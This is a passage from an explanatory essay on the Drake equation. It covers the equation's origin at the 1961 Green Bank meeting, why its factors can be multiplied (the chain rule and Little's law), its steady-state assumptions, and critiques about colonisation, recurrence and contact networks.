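# The Drake equation as a product of uncertain factors: what it does and does not establish

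## What is the Drake equation, and what was it written for?

The Drake equation is a formula for estimating how many civilisations in the Milky Way give off signals, or other signs of themselves, that astronomers around another star could detect. A civilisation here means a technological one, so a planet with only microbes, or with intelligent animals that have no technology, does not count. Frank Drake, an American radio astronomer, wrote the equation in 1961. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which the galaxy forms stars to the number of years an average civilisation stays detectable, to give the number of detectable civilisations, N. Astronomers have since measured the first few factors with some success. For the last few, they have only the Earth as an example, so estimates are largely opinion.

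Drake had already searched for such signals between April and July 1960, when he pointed a radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, at two nearby stars, Tau Ceti and Epsilon Eridani. He found nothing, but the search attracted a lot of press, and J. Peter Pearman, a staff officer at the US National Academy of Sciences, wanted a meeting of experts to consider whether anyone should look further. He asked in particular whether the chance of a detection was too slim to be of interest. Some of his correspondents did not expect an answer. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg thought a meeting might give people more confidence in the field, but he also warned Pearman that "very little will be settled by it" (Lederberg 1961).

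Drake had to set the agenda for the meeting. Drake (2010) recounts in *The Origin of the Drake Equation* that he listed what one would need to know to discover life in space. He could not rank the items because they all seemed equally important, but he noticed that multiplying them together gave the number of civilisations he was after. On 1 November 1961 he wrote the equation on a blackboard at Green Bank in front of about a dozen people, including the physicist Philip Morrison, the observatory's director Otto Struve and the astronomer Carl Sagan, then 26. Each factor was a subject for discussion, which gave the meeting "seven topics, seven sessions", as Drake put it in *Reflections on the Equation* (2013).

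Drake later wrote that the equation "didn't take any deep intellectual effort or insight on my part". In *The Drake Equation Turns 50*, an interview with his daughter, the science writer Nadia Drake, he recalled knowing that the answer would be "only as good as the thing we knew the least about". People who defend the equation often cite this history. Nadia Drake (2021), in *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions*, quotes the astronomer Jason Wright, who calls it silly to attack the whole search by attacking a formula that Drake never meant to be precise. Wright's point is fair, but Drake also wrote in his 2013 reflections that the goal was to estimate the number of detectable civilisations. The equation was both an agenda and a calculation from the start, and the arguments since then, up to the proposal by Gertz (2021), in *The Drake Equation at 60*, to abandon it, are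 mostly about the calculation.

### The seven factors

In its usual form, where writing symbols side by side means multiplying them, the equation reads:

$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

The last two columns below hold the lowest and highest values that writers usually attribute to the 1961 meeting.

| Factor | Meaning | Unit | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $R_*$ | rate at which stars form in the Milky Way | stars per year | 1 | 1 |
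| $f_p$ | fraction of those stars that have planets | none | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| $n_e$ | planets able to support life, for each star that has planets | planets per star | 1 | 5 |
| $f_l$ | fraction of those planets on which life begins | none | 1 | 1 |
| $f_i$ | fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | none | 1 | 1 |
| $f_c$ | fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce a detectable technology | none | 0.1 | 0.2 |
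| L | average time for which a civilisation stays detectable | years | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |

The four factors written with an $f$ are conditional fractions. Each is the share of cases passing one step that also pass the next. For example, $f_i$ is the share of planets with life that produce intelligence, so a small $f_l$ does not make $f_i$ smaller.

The units show what the equation calculates. Stars formed per year times planets per star gives planets per year. Multiplying by the fractions, which have no units, reduces this to the number of new detectable civilisations per year. Multiplying this rate by L, in years, cancels the years and leaves a number of civilisations. For example, if one new civilisation becomes detectable every ten years and each stays detectable for 1,000 years, the galaxy holds about 100 of them at any one time.

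Several of these definitions vary between sources. The plaque that now marks the spot at Green Bank, as transcribed in Read the Plaque's *Drake Equation*, defines $R_*$ as the formation rate of "solar type" stars. Drake's own account counts "good suns", by which he meant all stars except the few very massive ones that die too soon. The choice affects the rate: Nadia Drake gives roughly one a year for sunlike stars, while her father was using ten a year by the time of their interview. Either definition works if every later factor refers to the same set of stars. The plaque also defines $f_c$ as the fraction that *attempt* interstellar communication, while Drake's list includes all those *capable* of it.

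People most often misread L. It measures how long a civilisation's signals last, but the radio astronomer Jill Tarter complains in Nadia Drake's article that readers take it for the lifespan of the civilisation itself. A civilisation could go quiet without dying, for instance by moving its television from broadcast towers to cables, and it could also leave behind a transmitter that outlives it. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) stresses that N, the total number of detectable civilisations the equation predicts in the galaxy, includes our own.

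### The numbers from Green Bank

Multiplying the low column gives 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20 civilisations. The high column gives 1 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 100,000,000 = 50 million, which is 2.5 million times as many. Most of that spread comes from L, which varies 100,000-fold, while the other six factors together vary only 25-fold.

The best-known summary of the meeting is that "N is about L". Drake recalled that the first six factors multiplied to roughly 1, so the number of civilisations, N, was about equal to the number of years an average one lasts, L. Struve closed the meeting with a toast to L, hoping it would prove to be a very large number. According to Billings (2013), in *Five Billion Years of Solitude*, Drake guessed in 1961 that L might be 10,000 years and that the galaxy therefore held perhaps 10,000 civilisations.

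The attributed values in the table do not quite support the slogan "N is about L", though. The first six factors multiply to somewhere between 0.02 and 0.5, so the slogan overstates N by at least a factor of two. According to Billings, Morrison estimated that if the average civilisation lasted only a decade, there would most likely be just one in the galaxy at any time, which suggests he had a product of about 0.1 in mind. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox via passive SETI* (2025) describes Drake's 1965 paper as giving a product of about 1 or less and an L of 1,000 to 10,000 years, which would make L closer to an upper limit on N than an estimate of it.

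It is not even certain that the group produced these values. *The Drake Equation*, an article from the SETI Institute, whose first president was Drake, says that the scientists of 1961 "didn't write down any estimates" for the factors. But Drake remembered that "we plugged in our best estimates for each of the factors", and Billings also reports that the group guessed one-tenth to one-fifth for $f_c$. The two versions are compatible if people guessed aloud and nobody kept a table. Pearman's aims for the meeting favour Drake, I'd say decisively on whether the group made estimates, since it could hardly have judged the odds of a detection without some numbers.

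The numbers themselves are harder to establish. Drake's account comes from a book he published three decades later, and his recollections vary even on simpler matters, such as how many people came. Morrison's decade falls well outside the attributed range for L. Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011), in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*, list a different set of 1961 estimates: ten stars a year, 0.5, 2, 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 10,000 years, which gives N = 10. They credit this set to Drake's book with Dava Sobel, the same book from which he adapted his story of a product near 1. But the first six values in their list multiply to 0.001, a thousand times less, so the two accounts cannot both describe the same meeting. Drake and his guests very probably did guess at values, and the table above is the version that later writers have mostly repeated.

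### Sagan's version

Carl Sagan later popularised a form of the equation that looks different. In his television series *Cosmos* (1980) he started from the number of stars in the galaxy, $N_*$, instead of the rate at which they form. To compensate, he replaced L with a fraction, $f_L$, the share of a planet's lifetime during which it has a detectable civilisation:

$$N = N_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, f_L$$

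The two forms agree if stars have formed at a constant rate. Let T be the age of the galaxy, and assume a planet's lifetime is roughly the same. Then the number of stars is the yearly rate times the number of years, $N_* = R_* \times T$, and the fraction is $f_L = L / T$. Substituting both into Sagan's version cancels T and gives Drake's. CUNY's *The Drake Equation and the Fermi Paradox*, a teaching text, divides 100 billion stars by 10 billion years to get ten stars a year. If L is 10,000 years, $f_L$ is one in a million. Without the middle factors, Sagan's form gives 100 billion × one-millionth = 100,000, and Drake's gives 10 × 10,000 = 100,000.

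The rate of star formation has not been constant, however. Lawn, in *What Are the Odds of Alien Contact*, notes that some astronomers put $R_*$ at about 1 based on the galaxy's current star formation, which was faster in the past. He prefers to divide the number of stars by the galaxy's age, and adopts 10. (His own figures, 200 to 400 billion stars over 10 billion years, give 20 to 40.) So two people who agree about everything else can differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on which method they use.

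### Averages, and the chance of none

Every number so far has been a point estimate, a single value used for an uncertain quantity. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) observe in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that people almost always use the equation this way. The alternative is a probability distribution, which assigns a likelihood to each possible value. A distribution has more than one kind of average, such as the mean and the median, and for the Drake equation these can differ enormously.

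At lectures, Drake would ask everyone in the room to write down a guess for L. In an example he gave, 90 out of 100 people guess 100 years, nine guess 2,000 years and one guesses a billion. The median guess is 100 years, but the mean is about 10 million, almost entirely because of the one guess of a billion. In an interview, Drake called this kind of result "intuitively offensive" and said he would rather take the geometric mean, which multiplies n values together and takes the nth root. He said this led him to 10,000 years, but the geometric mean of the guesses in his example is about 150 years.

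The equation needs the ordinary mean of civilisations' lifetimes, because N depends on the total time they exist, and one civilisation that lasts a billion years adds as much to that total as ten million that last a century each. But Drake's example confuses variation in lifetimes between civilisations with uncertainty about their average. If lifetimes really vary like this from one civilisation to another, the average L is 10 million years and the galaxy is full of old civilisations. The guesses in the lecture hall, however, are opinions about a single unknown average. If that average is probably 100 years, with a 1% chance of a billion, then N is probably small and has a slight chance of being gigantic, and "10 million" describes neither case. Sturrock (1980), in *Uncertainty in Estimates of the Number of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, made much the same point about a calculation of Sagan's.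 He argued that averaging the two possibilities is fine for finding the mean of N, but anyone who wants to know how likely a small N is should keep them separate.

N is a mean as well. It is the expected number of civilisations, the average one would find over many galaxies with the same factors, and it can be 0.3 even though no galaxy contains three-tenths of a civilisation. The actual number varies around it by chance. Glade and colleagues worked out how, for a galaxy where civilisations appear at random and independently, at a steady rate, and where their lifetimes are independent too. The number present at a given time then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare independent events, and its mean is exactly the Drake product. The probability of finding k civilisations is

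$$P(k) = \frac{N^k e^{-N}}{k!}$$

and for k = 0 this reduces to $e^{-N}$, where e is about 2.718.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. If a billion planets each have a one-in-a-billion chance of having a detectable civilisation today, the expected number, N, is 1. The chance that any one planet has none is 0.999999999, and the chance that all of them have none is that number to the power of a billion, or about 0.37, which is $e^{-1}$. There is also a 37% chance of exactly one civilisation and a 26% chance of two or more. The chance of none rises to 90% at N = 0.1 and falls below 1% at N = 5.

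The Milky Way has at least one civilisation, ours. But since the model treats civilisations as independent, our presence does not change the odds for any others, and for a given N the chance that we are alone in the galaxy is also $e^{-N}$. (Independence could fail, as Glade and colleagues concede, because contact with a long-lived community might change how long its neighbours last.) With N = 20, the lowest answer from the Green Bank values, that chance is about two in a billion. This result depends on the assumptions that life starts on every suitable planet and that intelligence always follows, which nobody at the meeting was in a position to know.

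## Why can the factors be multiplied, and what has to be true for that?

The product of the seven factors equals N if two conditions hold. First, each factor must describe exactly the cases that passed the step before it. An exact rule of probability then lets us multiply the first six factors to get the birth rate, the number of new civilisations per year. Second, civilisations must appear and disappear at equal average rates, which scientists call a steady state. Multiplying the birth rate by L then gives the number of civilisations that exist at one time. The factors do not have to be independent for the multiplication to work.

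### The chain rule

Suppose 1,000 stars form, and 500 of them have planets. Around those 500 stars there are 1,000 planets able to support life, an average of two each. Life begins on 200 of these planets, intelligence evolves on 10 of the 200, and 5 of the 10 produce a detectable technology. So $f_p$ is 0.5, $n_e$ is 2, $f_l$ is 0.2, $f_i$ is 0.05 and $f_c$ is 0.5. Their product is 0.005, or 5 civilisations for every 1,000 stars, which is the right answer. It has to be, because each factor is one count divided by the count before it:

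$$\frac{500}{1000}\times\frac{1000}{500}\times\frac{200}{1000}\times\frac{10}{200}\times\frac{5}{10}=\frac{5}{1000}$$

Every count in the middle appears once on top and once underneath, so everything cancels except the first number and the last.

This is a case of the chain rule of probability. For any two events, the probability of both is the probability of one times the probability of the other *given* the one:

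$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, illustrate the rule with birthplaces. The share of all people who were born in Sydney equals the share born in Australia times the share of that group born in Sydney. They describe the Drake equation as the most famous use of the rule in astrobiology. The rule works in both cases because each group is part of the one before it. Everyone born in Sydney was born in Australia, and every planet with intelligence has life. Glade and colleagues point out that $f_l \times f_i \times f_c$ therefore equals a single probability, the chance that a planet able to support life develops a technological civilisation.

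One factor in the chain, $n_e$, is an average number of planets per star, so it can be larger than 1 and is not a probability. The cancelling works the same way for averages. Brian Tung (2006) shows this in an essay also called *The Drake Equation*, where he writes that step as an expected value and the later ones as probabilities.

The fractions do have to be conditional. In the example, intelligence evolves on 10 of 1,000 suitable planets, or 1%. But using 1% for $f_i$ would give 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 2 planets with intelligence instead of 10, because the 1% already accounts for the planets where life never began. The correct value is 10 out of the 200 planets where life began, or 5%.

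The chain rule sets no minimum for a conditional fraction. If intelligence evolved on only one living planet in a billion, $f_i$ would still be valid. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) also treats the middle factors as conditional probabilities, but puts such probabilities between 0.1 and 1, a restriction the chain rule doesn't impose. With that restriction, the product of six could never fall below one in a million.

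### Three meanings of "independent"

The chain rule is easy to confuse with the simpler rule students usually learn first, that the probabilities of *independent* events multiply. This may be why people often say the equation assumes its factors are independent. That claim can mean at least three things.

The factors can be multiplied even if the steps are related, so that a planet where life begins easily is also more likely than others to produce intelligence. Suppose that of 1,000 suitable planets, 500 are warm and 500 are cold. Life begins on 200 of the warm planets, and 20 of those produce intelligence. Life begins on only 10 of the cold planets, and none of those produces intelligence. Warm planets favour both steps, so the steps are strongly related. The fraction of suitable planets where life begins, $f_l$, is 210/1,000, and the fraction of those living planets that produce intelligence,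 $f_i$, is 20/210. Their product is 20/1,000, which is the correct fraction of suitable planets that produce intelligence.

The average for each factor has to weight each kind of planet by the number that reached that step. In this example, intelligence evolves on 10% of warm planets with life and 0% of cold ones. Since 200 of the 210 planets with life are warm, 20 planets have intelligence. Averaging the two kinds equally would give $f_i$ = 5% and only about 10 planets with intelligence. The weighting matters in practice because scientists will probably measure or estimate the different fractions from different samples of planets.

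Independence can also mean that planets do not influence one another. The average number of civilisations is the sum of each planet's chance of having one, whether or not the planets are related. But the $e^{-N}$ formula for the chance that the galaxy is empty does need planets to be independent. Suppose civilisations appear only in clusters of ten, the clusters are independent of one another, and the average galaxy has a tenth of a cluster. N is still 1, but the chance that the galaxy is empty is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, compared with 37% if planets were independent.

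Finally, calling the factors independent can mean that our errors about them are unrelated, so that overestimating $f_l$ does not make us more likely to overestimate $f_i$. Related errors change how far off our estimate of N is likely to be, but not whether the true values multiply to the true N.

### When the definitions don't match

Much the easiest way to break the chain is to take a number from one definition and multiply it by a number from another. Say astronomers survey 1,000 planets:

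| Planets | Number | With life | Fraction with life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth-like | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All others | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |

The number of planets with life is 59, whether we multiply all 1,000 planets by 5.9% or multiply the 100 Earth-like planets by 50% and the other 900 by 1%, then add the results. Suppose one team counts all 1,000 planets and another studies only the Earth-like ones and finds life on half of them. Both results are correct, but multiplying them gives 500 planets with life, more than eight times too many. The opposite mistake, multiplying the 100 Earth-like planets by 5.9%, gives about 6.

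*Superhabitable Worlds* (2014) collects differing definitions of $\eta_\oplus$ ("eta-Earth"), the symbol astronomers use for the frequency of Earth-like planets. Some authors count stars of any type that have an Earth-mass planet in the habitable zone, the range of distances from a star where a planet could have liquid water on its surface. Others count only Sun-like stars, or look for planets "like Earth" without defining the phrase. These definitions lead to different estimates. The fraction of stars with at least one such planet can also differ from the average number of such planets per star, which the Drake equation needs. If 10 stars out of 100 have three each and the rest have none, the fraction is 0.1 and the average is 0.3.

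The factors must also describe the same stars. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, starts with an average of about eight stars formed a year and keeps only the 10% whose masses are close to the Sun's. Surveys of roughly Sun-like stars suggest that about 20% have a planet of suitable size and orbit, so he gets 8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16 and adopts 0.1 habitable planets a year. Without the 10%, he would have applied a figure for Sun-like stars to every star in the galaxy, and the answer would have been ten times larger. Prantzos leaves out red dwarfs, which are small and numerous, and says that including them would raise the number of planets by a factor of 10 to 20. Including them requires knowing how often red dwarfs have suitable planets.

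It can be hard to say where one factor ends and the next begins. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) notes that a planet's size and temperature could be included either in the definition of a habitable planet or in the fraction of habitable planets that develop life. Either choice is fine. But if life needs some property that half of planets lack, counting it in both factors makes the answer half what it should be, and counting it in neither makes the answer twice what it should be.

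Astronomers may soon face this problem with real data for $f_l$. *The DRAKE mission* (2022), a proposal to measure how often life occurs by studying planets' atmospheres, defines $f_l$ as the share of terrestrial planets in habitable zones where life has emerged. This clear definition excludes life in, for example, an ocean under the ice of a moon. Multiplying the measured fraction by a count of habitable places that includes such moons would repeat the mistake in the table.

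Gertz makes a subtler mistake in his critique of the equation. He defines $f_c$ as the fraction of intelligent species that are trying to communicate with Earth "at our present time", and then multiplies by L, the time for which they keep transmitting. A species that transmits for longer is already more likely to be transmitting now, so his version counts duration twice. For the multiplication to work, $f_c$ has to be the fraction of intelligent species that ever transmit.

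### Birth rate times lifetime

The chain rule gives new civilisations per year. Getting from there to the number that exist now takes a different rule, which Tung explains with Disneyland. If 5,000 people enter the park every hour and stay for eight hours on average, the park holds 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 people on average. It doesn't matter whether they arrive one at a time or in groups of 100, or whether some stay for four hours and others for ten. This is Little's law, which the researcher John Little published in 1961, the year of the Green Bank meeting. With a birth rate written as B, it says

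$$N = B \times L$$

The law requires a system that neither grows nor shrinks in the long run. Prantzos (2013), in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, derives the same formula from radioactive decay. If atoms last L years on average, a sample of N atoms loses N/L each year. If B new atoms also form each year, the number stops changing when B = N/L, or N = B × L. Below that level, more atoms form than decay and the number rises, while above it the number falls. A population of civilisations likewise settles at B × L if B and L stay constant for long enough.

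Kipping (2021), in *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes*, derives the product by adding up the civilisations that survive from each past year. In the earlier case, one new civilisation appears every ten years and the average lifetime is 1,000 years. If every civilisation has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in any given year, the expected number today is 0.1 from this year, plus 0.1 × 0.999 from last year, plus 0.1 × 0.999² from the year before, and so on. The sum is 0.1/0.001 = 100, the same as 0.1 × 1,000.

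How long is "long enough"? Glade and colleagues, whose model has civilisations appearing at random at a steady rate from a time when there were none, show that the expected number after t years is

$$N(t) = B \int_0^t r(u)\,du$$

where r(u) is the share of civilisations that survive to age u. As t grows, the integral approaches the mean lifetime, L, and the result becomes the Drake equation. If there is a maximum lifetime, the two are identical once t has passed it. Their version works for any pattern of lifetimes, so Kipping's assumption of a constant yearly risk is convenient but not necessary.

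If civilisations last thousands of years, the galaxy has had plenty of time to reach a steady state, but if they last billions, it may not have. With Kipping's constant risk, the integral gives $N(t) = B L (1 - e^{-t/L})$. If L were 10 billion years and the first civilisations had appeared 5 billion years ago, the galaxy would hold only 39% of the number the Drake equation gives. This mainly affects the most optimistic estimates, which tend to have a very large L.

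Disasters that sterilise much of the galaxy could also reset t. Glade and colleagues consider such disasters, including gamma-ray bursts (extremely powerful explosions that occur when some massive stars collapse or two neutron stars merge). The relevant t is then the time since the last disaster. If t is shorter than the typical lifetime, N depends more on t than on L.

Even in a steady state, the galaxy can at times have no civilisations. In Prantzos's example, civilisations each last two million years and appear once every ten million years. N is 0.2, so in this case the galaxy has a civilisation 20% of the time. Each would spend its whole existence alone, though many others might have come and gone before it. Kipping adds that if civilisations have been appearing for much longer than they typically last, the extinct ones far outnumber the living. With a lifetime of 10,000 years and a steady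 birth rate over 10 billion years, there would have been a million civilisations for each one alive today.

### A galaxy that changes

Even if N settles quickly, the birth rate itself may have changed over time. Prantzos (2013) points out that nothing in the equation refers to dates, though the star of a civilisation that exists today formed long ago, about 4.5 billion years in our case. The relevant star formation rate is therefore the one from back then. For the Milky Way he thinks this matters little, since there is good evidence that it has formed stars at a roughly constant pace for billions of years. (He puts the past average at two or three times the present rate, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty in the later factors.)

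Elliptical galaxies formed practically all their stars in their first couple of billion years. Their star formation rate today is close to zero, so the Drake equation would predict almost no civilisations there, however many old stars with planets they contain. Prantzos suggests replacing the equation with a formula in which a single generation of civilisations appears after a delay and then dies out exponentially. As printed, his formula starts from the total number of stars and leaves out the middle factors, so a user would need to put them back.

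*Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) derives the Drake equation from a much more general mathematical description, which makes its assumptions easier to see. Stars must have formed at a constant rate, civilisations must be much younger than the galaxy, and most stars must live long enough for a civilisation to develop. In the simplest version, the delay between a star's birth and the appearance of its civilisation is always the same. The paper adds that a spread of delays is necessary for galaxies where star formation stopped about 10 billion years ago.

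The best-known objection of this kind comes from the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, who says in *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI* (2004) that the equation's main shortcoming is its "lack of temporal structure". He worries less about star formation, because the early stars formed with few of the heavy elements that rocky planets need and so would have added little to N. He is more concerned that other factors may have changed much more sharply. Gamma-ray bursts, for example, may have prevented complex life across most of the galaxy until they became rare enough.

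Ćirković illustrates this with a toy model in which the galaxy is 12 billion years old. For the first 11 billion years $f_l$ is one in a million, and for the last billion years it is 0.9, so its average is about 0.07. With a star formation rate of five a year, one suitable planet per system and 0.1 for each of the other fractions, the average gives N = 0.000036 × L. But the galaxy is now in its favourable phase, so the right value of $f_l$ is 0.9, which gives N = 0.00045 × L, about twelve times more. If civilisations remain detectable for 100,000 years, N is about 4 using the average and 45 using the current value.

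Ćirković's argument is a good one against using averages over the galaxy's whole history, but it is less clearly an argument against the equation, since putting in 0.9 gives his own corrected answer. Much as with the warm and cold planets, the average has to cover the planets reaching that step now, not all planets at all times. But his scenario also casts doubt on the steady-state assumption, and changing one value does not fix that. If the galaxy suddenly became safe, planets that had formed over 11 billion years could all start developing complex life at about the same time. A birth rate based on how many stars form each year would not capture the resulting wave of civilisations.

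Ćirković's second objection would instead lower N. According to a study he cites, Earth-like planets are on average 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so many civilisations might be too advanced for us to communicate with. He proposes multiplying L by the fraction of a civilisation's lifetime during which we could communicate with it. But if L is defined as the time for which we could detect a civilisation, as it is in Drake's version, it already includes this correction.

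Other researchers have since taken up his main objection. *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time* (2019) criticises most past studies of the search for civilisations, notably the Drake equation, for assuming that life has appeared at a constant rate. *Beyond the Drake Equation* (2023) replaces the first few factors with equations that follow the formation of stars, heavy elements and habitable planets through time. This is clearly better for the factors that astronomers can measure. But nobody knows how the rate at which intelligence originates has changed, and such a model needs the whole history of that rate instead of the single number used in the Drake equation.

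### Two rates and a limited number of places

Kipping instead simplifies the equation to two quantities, the rate at which civilisations appear and the rate at which they end, and N is the first divided by the second. He argues that civilisations have appeared at a roughly constant rate over the last 100 million years or so, because the galaxy has hardly changed in that time.

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, list the advantages of the two-quantity version. Nobody has to decide whether $R_*$ should be the current star formation rate or the rate 4.4 billion years ago, because the equation uses the current rate at which civilisations appear. How they appear doesn't matter either, since every possible route adds to the same total. They call the formalism "indisputable", which is fair, but only because we learn so little from it. It merges the star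 formation rate and the frequency of planets, which astronomers can measure, with the chance of intelligence, which they can't, into a birth rate about which we know nothing directly. Kipping and Lewis concede that it would be less useful for organising a conference.

They also found a fault that Kipping's version shares with the original equation. Since nothing limits L, one can choose values that put more civilisations in the galaxy than there are stars. Their solution comes from ecology, where a habitat can hold only so many organisms. They suppose that the galaxy has a fixed number of places where a civilisation could be, and that a new one can only appear in an empty place. "Places" could be planets, star systems or even volumes of space. In a steady state, births in the empty places balance deaths in the full ones:

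$$(\text{all places} - \text{full places}) \times \text{birth rate} = \text{full places} \times \text{death rate}$$

Both rates here are per place. Writing r for the birth rate divided by the death rate, and F for the fraction of places that are full, this rearranges to

$$F = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

They tested it with 1,000 places, a birth rate of 3 per empty place and a death rate of 0.2 per full place, both per unit of time. These rates give r = 15 and F = 15/16, so 937.5 places should be full on average. In 50 simulations that started from an empty galaxy, the number rose to about that level and then fluctuated around it. The ordinary formula would give 1,000 × 15 = 15,000 civilisations, which is more than the 1,000 places can hold.

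The correction is tiny when civilisations are rare. At r = 0.01, F is 0.0099, so the ordinary product is only 1% too high. At r = 0.1 it is 10% too high, and at r = 1 it is double the true number. Most estimates of N put at most a few million civilisations among 100 billion stars or more, so the limited number of stars makes little difference to them. Kipping and Lewis wanted the formula mainly for an argument about prior probabilities, which depends on the whole curve.

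The limit on places also changes the time the population takes to settle, which becomes about 1 divided by the sum of the two rates. If the galaxy changes much more slowly than that, N stays close to its steady-state value, which shifts gradually with the conditions.

### What the product leaves out

Knowing all seven factors perfectly would not cure the remaining faults, because they concern things that the equation has no place for.

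There may be several routes to a civilisation, but the Drake equation describes only one, from a star to a planet, life, intelligence and technology. Tung observes that probabilities multiply when a series of things must all happen and add when any one of several will do, and that the equation contains "no additions". Gertz lists other places where life might exist, including moons with oceans under their ice and planets that drift through space without a star. None of these would count if $n_e$ covers only Earth-like planets in habitable zones, and the drifting planets are also left out because the equation starts with the rate of star formation.

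This fault is easy to fix in principle. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* suggests treating the equation as a sum over different classes of planet, each with its own values. The table of 1,000 planets gave 59 this way, by adding 50 Earth-like planets with life to 9 others. The classes must not overlap, and each new class adds its own unknown fractions.

The equation also omits the possibility that civilisations could appear more than once on the same planet. The engineer Robert Zubrin calls it "patently incorrect" for this reason. In Zubrin (2018), *Mistakes in the Drake Equation*, he argues that if an asteroid wiped out humanity, Earth might need only some tens of millions of years to produce another technological species, since our own ancestors were no cleverer than otters 30 million years ago. He first uses the Drake equation with a lifetime of 50,000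 years and gets 400 civilisations. He then assumes that two billion mature living planets each produce a new civilisation every 20 million years, and gets 5 million.

Repetition explains less of the 12,500-fold difference than it seems to. Both of Zubrin's calculations imply about two billion living planets over the galaxy's 10 billion years, but the second assumes that all of them produce a civilisation, rather than one in 25, which accounts for a factor of 25. The other 500 comes from allowing each planet one civilisation every 20 million years for 10 billion years. Both assumptions are generous. Earth has had life for around four billion years and, so far as we know, has produced one technological species, and the otter argument starts from a planet that already had mammals. But Zubrin is right that a fraction can't be larger than 1, so if civilisations do recur, $f_i \times f_c$ has to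 be replaced by an average number of civilisations per living planet.

The equation leaves out the possibility that civilisations spread to other stars, which could affect the result more than any other omission. Zubrin estimates that settlement might advance at an average of 0.25% of the speed of light. A typical civilisation would have existed for 25,000 years so far, so its settlements would extend 62.5 light-years in every direction, a region with about 3,000 stars. The territories of his 5 million civilisations would then contain about 15 billion stars, or 3.75% of the galaxy's total. If civilisations lasted 200,000 years and spread twice as fast, they would cover the whole galaxy.

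Whether this makes N wrong depends on what N counts. Prantzos (2020) treats a civilisation and all its colonies as one, because the colonies did not arise separately, and lets the territory grow while N stays the same. But someone who wants to know how many inhabited systems a telescope might find should count each colony, and then births depend on how many civilisations already exist. Let each one found c new colonies a year that count as civilisations of their own. The balance of births and deaths becomes B + cN = N/L, which gives

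$$N = \frac{B L}{1 - cL}$$

If the average civilisation founds half a colony in its lifetime (cL = 0.5), N is twice the Drake value. At 0.9, it is ten times the Drake value. If the average is one or more, there is no steady state, and numbers grow until something else stops them, such as a lack of places to settle. Kipping and Lewis cite estimates that even slow probes, at 30 kilometres a second, would fill the galaxy within about a billion years. So small differences in how readily civilisations spread could matter more than any of the first six factors.

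Civilisations might also affect how long their neighbours last. Smith (2022), in *Communicating extraterrestrial intelligence (CETI) interaction models based on the Drake equation*, models this by letting L depend on N. In the simplest case, each civilisation adds a fixed number of years to the others' lifetimes or subtracts it. Suppose the birth rate is one per century and an isolated civilisation lasts 1,000 years, so that the usual N is 10. If each neighbour adds 50 years, N = 0.01 × (1,000 + 50N), which gives N = 20. If each neighbour subtracts 50 years, N is about 7. Smith concludes that N in this case would grow exponentially or fall to zero, but balancing births and deaths gives these steady values instead. In his more elaborate model, neighbours help only once there are enough of them, and the number of civilisations has a maximum of 50. With the same birth rate and lifetime and a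 threshold of five neighbours, N can climb well past 10 to the maximum. With higher thresholds it mostly stays around 10. Little's law holds in all these cases, but we can't fix L first and then multiply it in, because L depends partly on N.

The equation also gives very little information about the chance of contact, although the Green Bank meeting was held to estimate the odds of a detection. Prantzos remarks that ten civilisations spread across the galaxy are in a very different position from ten in one star cluster. He estimates the typical distance between neighbours by spreading N civilisations evenly over a disc with a radius of about 40,000 light-years. For the lowest Green Bank answer, N = 20, that distance is roughly 18,000 light-years, so a message and its reply would take 36,000 years. L in that case was only 1,000 years, so all 20 civilisations would be long gone before any answer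 arrived.

Kohji Tsumura's *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks* (2026) develops this idea into models of the galaxy as a network. Two civilisations are linked if light can travel between them within one lifetime, L. The network then depends on the average number of other civilisations within that distance. If the birth rate stays the same, this average grows with the cube of L, because doubling the lifetime doubles the number of civilisations and quadruples the area each one can reach. A civilisation is likely to have at least one neighbour within reach once the average is about 1, and a large connected network forms at about 4.5.

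The galaxy is also much more crowded towards its centre. In Tsumura's reference case, with N = 91 and a lifetime of 6,100 years, the average is exactly 1 at the Sun's distance from the centre, about 27,000 light-years. It reaches 4.5 only within about 14,000 light-years of the centre. So a single value of N gives a connected centre and isolated outskirts, and we would be somewhere in between.

*Spacetime Contactability in Galactic Civilization Networks* (Tsumura, 2026) then allows for signals that outlive their senders. A civilisation can hear any signal that passes during its own lifetime, and the senders of those signals may have appeared at any time in a period twice as long as that lifetime. So over its lifetime it hears, on average, twice as many others as are active within range at any one moment. Replies are much rarer, because an answer has to arrive before the original sender is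 gone.

Tsumura works out what our having heard no signals would imply if we had surveyed the sky perfectly, though no actual search comes close. The average number of active civilisations within range of us would be at most 2.75, and a typical civilisation could hear up to 5.5 others in its lifetime. But if signals are detectable as far away as light travels in a lifetime, or further, it would on average complete less than one exchange with any of them. These figures assume that all civilisations have the same lifetime and detection range, and that they listen for as long as they transmit.

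## How well is each factor known today?

Astronomers have measured the star formation rate and the share of stars with planets fairly well. They have a rough estimate of how many rocky planets orbit at a suitable distance from their stars, but they don't know how many of those planets could support life. The only evidence about the other four factors still comes from Earth.

### The star formation rate, $R_*$

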